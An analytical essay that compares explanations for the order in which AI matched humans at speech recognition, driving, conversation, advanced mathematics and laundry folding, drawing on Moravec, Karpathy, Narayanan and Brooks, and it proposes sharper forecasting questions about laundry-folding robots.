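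In *On being wrong about AI*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains why he failed to foresee the progress. In 2009 he said that superhuman AI might plausibly take thousands of years. He says he meant this to express extreme uncertainty. He now thinks his mistake was to demand evidence only from people who predicted dramatic change, and not from those who assumed that things would stay much the same. He still knows of no principle that would have let him predict what happened.

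The machine learning theorist Misha Belkin replied to Aaronson's post that in 2010 researchers believed they understood learning theory fairly well, and that this theory seemed to rule out such progress with any method then in sight. Belkin thinks they overestimated both their theory and the complexity of human intelligence. Peter Norvig, co-author of a standard AI textbook, said some of Ray Kurzweil's forecasts seemed to rest on little more than the assumption that exponential growth would continue. But he added that Kurzweil's record was better than his own, and that he had come to trust Kurzweil more over time.

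Aaronson also recalled missing an opportunity in 2014, the year of Eugene Goostman, when it struck him that someone could build a far better chatbot by training it on all the text on the internet. He wondered why the experts weren't trying this and assumed they had a good reason.

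## Explanations for the order and what each implies

Aaronson knows of no principle that would have let him predict AI's progress, but people have proposed several that might explain its order. AI matched people first at speech recognition, then at driving on mapped city streets, then at short typed conversation, and then at advanced mathematics. It is not yet clear whether robots can fold laundry as well and as fast as people. An explanation is more convincing if someone stated it before the events, because it is easy to find one that fits afterward.

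### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, gave the paradox its best-known form in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility.

Donald Michie had attributed the same illusion to a lifetime of practice, but Moravec attributed it to evolution. In a passage that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), Moravec says the sensory and motor parts of the brain encode a billion years of experience. He calls abstract thought "a new trick", perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and says it seems harder than it is because people have not yet mastered it.

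Moravec also had an argument about computing power, which came from his work on robots. As a student at Stanford, he took over a cart with bicycle wheels and a camera. According to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese retelling of a recent interview with Moravec, the cart stood still for 10 to 15 minutes while its computer processed the camera's images, then rolled forward a meter and stopped again.

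Moravec estimated how many operations a second the human retina performs and scaled that up to the size of the brain, which gave 10 trillion. His supervisor, John McCarthy, believed that the right program could reach human-level intelligence on a 1960s mainframe, which could perform about a million operations a second. Moravec's figure is ten million times larger, and computing power would take 35 years to grow that much if it doubled every 18 months, since the increase amounts to about 23 doublings. Moravec traced how much computing a dollar had bought over the previous century, starting with clerks who used pen and paper, and projected that machines would overtake the brain about 40 years after his book.

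The weakest step is scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, because the rest of the brain may not work the same way. Still, computing power helps explain when machine vision improved. Ernst Dickmanns also based his forecast on computing power, and he did not expect computers to be powerful enough for human-like vision before about 2010. Image recognition improved suddenly in 2012.

Moravec's paradox predicts that machines will master reasoning before perception and movement. Chess fits this order, since machines mastered it long before they could reliably recognize a pedestrian, and laundry probably fits too. Speech recognition and driving do not fit, because both depend on perception but reached parity before conversation or advanced mathematics. The prediction for conversation is unclear. Talking is easy for people, which should make it hard for machines, but language evolved recently,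 which should make it easy for them.

#### Narayanan's objections

Narayanan argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox, and that it seems true because researchers are interested in tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, or the reverse. They ignore tasks that are easy for both, such as judging how bright a picture is, and mostly avoid tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts.

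A table with invented numbers shows how much this matters.

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 40 tasks | 10 tasks |
| Hard for people | 10 tasks | 40 tasks |

Of these 100 tasks, 80 are about as hard for machines as for people, so the paradox is false. But someone who looks only at the other 20 will find that they all confirm it.

One reply is to use a list of tasks fixed before the results were known. The 32 tasks in the 2016 survey come close to this, although researchers chose those too. Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than experts expected in text and code and slower in robotics, roughly as Moravec would have predicted. But progress in games was also slower than experts expected, which Moravec would not have predicted.

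A second reply is that Moravec was comparing particular abilities, not describing all possible tasks. Vision took much longer than checkers, whatever other tasks researchers left out. Narayanan accepts that vision was once a standard example of the paradox and says it stopped being one after deep learning. He attributes the delay to the need for graphics chips, which researchers had only just begun to use for AI. This explanation counts against the paradox as a permanent rule but supports Moravec's argument about computing power.

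Narayanan also doubts that a machine can acquire abstract reasoning as a separate skill. Moravec's examples of easy reasoning included STRIPS, a program that planned tasks such as stacking blocks. Such programs worked when someone could write down all the rules, but failed in the real world, where reasoning needs common sense. Moravec had partly anticipated this, since he wrote that reasoning works only because much older, unconscious knowledge supports it.

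In the same essay, Narayanan called superhuman AI reasoning a myth. The proofs of autumn 2026 are strong evidence against that claim in mathematics. They are weaker evidence about law or management, because mathematics has fixed rules and Narayanan had always treated fields with fixed rules separately.

Moravec told his interviewer in April 2026 that AI was broadly on the path he had projected. The method surprised him, because he had expected engineers to design a separate module for each ability. Geoffrey Hinton worked on neural networks along the same corridor at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, but Moravec thought the networks merely imitated a structure that nobody understood, and he did not expect them to pass the Turing test. According to Huxiu, he also said that his latest robot vacuum cleaner was the first to do what he had hoped for in the 1980s.

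### Training data

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Karpathy accepts that evolution built a great deal into animals, such as a newborn zebra's ability to run after its mother within minutes. But he is wary of comparing machines with animals, because developers train machines to imitate what people have put on the internet rather than evolving them. If he is right, the order in which machines gain abilities should depend more on how much people have recorded of each ability than on how long ago it evolved.

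People have written trillions of words and transcribed many thousands of hours of speech. Useful driving data is harder to collect. Ordinary miles are easy to record, but they mostly show a car staying in its lane, and the cases that matter are rare.

ImageNet's main competition gave programs about 1,200 photographs of each kind of object. If a program needed as many examples of a driving situation that arises once every million miles, somebody would have to record about 1.2 billion miles of driving. Waymo's cars had driven about 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, which would contain about 270 examples. At 6 million miles a week, collecting all 1,200 examples of that one situation would take almost four years.

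Less suitable data exists for folding laundry. Many videos show people folding shirts, but they do not record how hard the fingers press or how the cloth feels, so a robot company has to collect much of that data itself.

The amount of data therefore predicts that speech and conversation come early, and driving and laundry late. It also explains why speech recognition kept improving as researchers moved from thousand-word tasks to recordings from the web. It explains the timing of conversation less well. The web already held a huge amount of text when Aaronson wondered in 2014 why nobody was training a chatbot on it, but parity took another eleven years because it also required the transformer and the computing power to train it.

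The amount of data also doesn't explain who was first in driving. Waymo, using lidar and detailed maps, reached driverless service years before Tesla, even though Tesla's customers drive far more miles than Waymo's few thousand cars. Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, still thinks Tesla's approach will scale better. Developers can also make up for missing data with simulation, as Pomerleau did when he generated 1,200 artificial roads for ALVINN.

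The shortage of rare cases may matter less in future. Karpathy's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that current models get basic perception and common sense from their general training. A car might then correctly interpret the gesture of someone waving traffic down a side road, even if it had never encountered that gesture before. Karpathy was not sure how much models gain this way.

### Tolerance of error

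A transcript with one wrong word in twenty is usually still useful. At an ordinary speaking speed of 150 words a minute, that is one mistake every eight seconds. American drivers are involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles, which at an average of 30 miles an hour is one death in about 12 billion seconds of driving. These figures show how much more reliability people demand of a car than of a transcript, although they are not directly comparable because most driving mistakes kill nobody.

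Karpathy describes going from a demonstration to a reliable system as "a march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. In general, a failure rate of *f* corresponds to −log₁₀ *f* nines. He says that each additional nine takes about the same amount of work, and that a demonstration needs only the first.

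He guesses that Tesla gained two or three nines in the roughly five years he was there, which is 1.7 to 2.5 years for each. To turn this into dates, one has to choose what counts as a single attempt. The table uses a 10-mile trip. Its middle row takes Patel's figure of one human mistake every 400,000 miles. (Patel also called this one mistake every seven years, which would mean driving 57,000 miles a year.)

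| Standard | Failures | Nines | Years after the first nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good demonstration | 1 in 10 trips | 1 | 0 |
| Patel's human driver | 1 in 40,000 trips | 4.6 | 6 to 9 |
| Human rate of deaths | 1 in 10 million trips | 7 | 10 to 15 |

Karpathy had a perfect ride with Waymo in about 2014, and the first large study to find fewer injury crashes covered driving up to 2023. The nine-year gap fits the middle row, but this is only a loose check because the pace comes from a different company and Karpathy was openly guessing.

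He gives no measurements to show that each nine takes the same amount of work, and it may not, because engineers usually have to see a failure before they can fix it. If a car fails once in 1,000 trips, finding ten failures takes about 10,000 trips. If it fails once in 10,000 trips, finding ten takes about 100,000. Each nine therefore needs ten times as much driving as the one before, and the time per nine stays constant only if the fleet or the amount of simulated driving also grows tenfold with each nine.

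The time needed to gain a nine also differs between tasks. On recorded telephone calls, the best word error rate fell from 19.3% in 2000 to 5.1% in 2017, a gain of less than six-tenths of a nine in 17 years. That is far slower than Karpathy's guess for Tesla. Speech recognition came first despite this slow progress because matching a person took only about 1.3 nines.

One explanation is that tasks that tolerate errors are automated sooner, which puts speech and conversation early and driving late. This explains particularly well why routine driving came so long after the first demonstrations, but it fails for laundry. A badly folded shirt does no harm and the robot can try again, so by this explanation robots should have been folding clothes years ago.

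Karpathy thinks the same problem will slow down AI in serious software work, where a mistake can expose millions of people's personal data. Companies can sometimes avoid the problem by making errors less harmful. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks contrasts Waymo's use of remote staff with the warehouse robots of his company, Robust AI. He says the robots have no remote operators because any worker nearby can grab a robot and redirect it.

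### Ease of checking

A computer can determine who won a game of chess, and the proof assistant Lean can check a proof. When a computer can score attempts, a program can make millions of them and learn from those that succeed, without waiting for a person to judge each one.

Suppose a model's attempts at a hard proof are right once in a thousand times. If it makes 5,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%, and a perfect checker will find it. Now suppose the checker wrongly accepts 1% of bad proofs. It will accept about 5 good proofs and 50 bad ones, so this small error rate lowers the chance that an accepted proof is right from 100% to about 9%.

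Most fields have nothing like Lean. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* gives the example of law, where an AI cannot write millions of legal arguments and find out at once which are good. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with easily verified results and its abilities on open-ended tasks. They asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

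Under this explanation, mathematics and programming should come early. Laundry should come late, because a robot cannot practice folding shirts millions of times overnight and a person has to judge the results. This is the best explanation for the largest error in the 2016 survey, which placed proving theorems fit for top journals more than forty years after folding laundry. Speech recognition fits too, because a program can count the errors in a transcript once a person has supplied the correct version.

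Conversation fits this explanation because the models learned by predicting the next word, which a computer can score, even though only a human judge can say whether a machine seems human. Forecasters who asked whether a computer could score a conversation should have asked whether it could score the training task.

Mathematics came after conversation, even though proofs are much easier to check, because a checker helps only if some attempts succeed. With a success rate of one in a billion, 5,000 attempts would almost certainly all fail. Karpathy had this problem at OpenAI with Universe, a project in which he tried to train a program to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The program hit keys more or less at random and almost never earned a reward, so it had little to learn from. He now says the project was "way too early". Programs that use computers today start from a language model,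 which has already learned from text what web pages are for. The models that proved theorems in 2026 were also trained on text first.

### Adoption

A machine's capability does not determine when people will use it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separate invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, creating a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and getting many law firms to use the tool is diffusion.

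Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. In medicine, for instance, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They want to know which of these delays institutions could safely shorten.

Past technologies support explanations based on slow adoption. Narayanan points out that factories took 40 years to replace steam power with electricity. Brooks estimates in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that even software typically takes 20 years or more to reach mass use, and hardware takes longer. For example, Linux appeared in 1991, and Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. Brooks saw a talk about Dickmanns's self-driving van in 1987 and first rode in one of Google's self-driving cars in 2012.

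Physical systems are slower to deploy because each copy costs money. Another robotaxi ride may need another car, while another chatbot conversation needs only a little computing. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Karpathy called software "a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world. He also mentioned law, insurance and public attitudes, including people who disable Waymo's cars by putting traffic cones on them.

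If adoption explains the order, machines should therefore be in routine use for speech and conversation well before driving and laundry, as they were. But adoption does not explain the order in which machines reach human parity, and people sometimes use them before they reach it. People used voice commands before machines matched professional transcribers, and they talked to ChatGPT more than two years before a language model beat real people in a Turing test. ChatGPT also spread in far less than Brooks's 20 years, partly because its users already had phones and browsers.

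When a machine is not widely used, it can be hard to tell whether adoption is slow or the machine is not ready. Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars, "despite their being safer than humans", as an example of people protecting the status quo. That may explain some of the resistance, but the cars have had problems too. By Brooks's account, Waymo itself took its cars off freeways in May 2026 after a number of safety incidents.

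Patel objects more generally that sufficiently capable AI might find its own place in the economy, as an experienced immigrant does by getting a job or starting a company. The history of electricity would then be a poor guide. Karpathy replied that this assumes a sudden jump for which he could find no precedent. Neither has shown that he is right. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical response to Narayanan and Kapoor, suggests that their essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, but that would not make the essay wrong.

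### How well the explanations fit

In this table, "early" means among the first three of the five tasks to reach parity, and bold type marks a correct prediction. The last row is about routine use rather than parity.

| Explanation | Speech | Driving | Conversation | Advanced mathematics | Laundry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity date | 2016 or 2017 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026, if people may choose the problems | Not established |
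| Moravec's paradox | Late | Late | Unclear | Early | **Late** |
| Training data | **Early** | Late | **Early** | Unclear | **Late** |
| Tolerance of error | **Early** | Late | **Early** | Unclear | Early |
| Ease of checking | **Early** | Late | Late | Early | **Late** |
| Adoption (routine use) | **Early** | **Late** | **Early** | Unclear | **Late** |

The classification of mathematics is unclear in two of the parity rows. In one, there is a lot of mathematical writing, but little of it was in a form that a computer could check. In the other, a single false step invalidates a proof, but a failed attempt does almost no harm.

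All four explanations of parity imply that driving would come late, but it came second, probably because Waymo made the task easier. It mapped the streets, fitted expensive sensors, stayed off freeways for years and kept people on hand to help. If parity required driving anywhere in any weather, no machine would have reached it yet, and all four predictions would be right. An obstacle that looks fundamental may delay only the general version of a task, because a company with enough money can often find a version that avoids it.

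The adoption explanation fits best in the table above, but it also had the easiest test, because its supporters already knew how speech recognition and conversation had turned out. The next table shows which explanations were proposed before the events.

| Explanation | When people stated it | What a forecaster should do |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec's paradox | 1988, before any of the parity dates | Estimate the computing power a task needs, and ignore how hard it feels |
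| Training data | 1980s for speech, mostly afterward for conversation | Count recorded examples of the rare cases, not total hours |
| Tolerance of error | 2016 for the miles needed to prove safety, 2025 for Karpathy's nines | Write down the failure rate that users will accept, and count the nines still missing |
| Ease of checking | January 2026 in Narayanan's essay, before that year's proofs but after the rest | Ask what a computer can score, and whether any attempts already succeed |
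| Adoption | 2025 and 2026 in these essays, after speech and conversation | Forecast routine use separately, and list who has to approve it, pay for it or change their habits |

Moravec's paradox was the boldest prediction and fits the actual order worst, partly because it was made early, whereas people who wrote later could choose explanations that fitted. Laundry is a fairer test of all the explanations because we don't yet know when machines will master it. Only the explanation based on tolerance of error predicts that laundry will come early.

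Narayanan would rather not forecast capabilities. He argues that new abilities spread slowly enough for people to wait until a technology exists before responding to it, and that governments wasted the 15 years they had to prepare for self-driving cars. This approach works for robotaxis but would have worked less well for ChatGPT, which schools and employers had to deal with within months.

### One question rewritten

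Someone could answer the question "When will robots be able to fold laundry?" with the date of an impressive video, a fair contest with a person, or a machine in use at home. The video is the least useful. Steve Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that a company may show the one success in 100 attempts, arrange the scene to suit the robot, or edit the recording to make the robot look faster. Brooks similarly criticizes videos of humanoid robots in "homes" that are really movie sets with wide, clear walkways.

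The three questions below ask for separate dates. The numbers are only suggestions, but a forecaster needs some numbers.

| Date | Question |
|---|---|
| Demonstration | When will a robot with no human control first fold 20 garments in a row, chosen by an outsider from a mixed basket, in front of independent observers? |
| Parity | When will a robot first fold 500 such garments at least as fast as the median of 20 clothing store employees, with folds that judges rate as equally good without knowing who made them? |
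| Routine use | When will at least 1% of US households have had a robot fold most of their laundry for six months, with remote human help in fewer than one load in 100? |

Twenty successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 15%, by the rule Kalra and Paddock used for cars, which is enough for a demonstration but not for a product. The parity question uses the standard of the 2016 survey. Remote help is limited because of Brooks's experience with his 2018 forecasts for driverless taxis, which distinguished fixed stops from pickup anywhere, and ten cities from fifty, but did not say whether a remote operator was allowed. He has since had to relax one of those forecasts to include services like Waymo's.

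Separate questions also show where forecasters disagree. Suppose someone gives a 54% chance of parity by 2032. If robots reach it, they think there is a 40% chance of routine use by 2036. If robots don't, they still allow 10%, because a slow robot that works overnight could be worth having. Their overall chance of routine use by 2036 is

0.54 × 0.40 + 0.46 × 0.10 = 0.26.

A second forecaster might also say 26% but give parity a 90% chance, because they expect a robot that works well but costs too much. The original question would have hidden this difference. With the rewritten questions, a successful contest in 2030 should lead the first forecaster to raise their estimate of routine use considerably and the second to change theirs very little.
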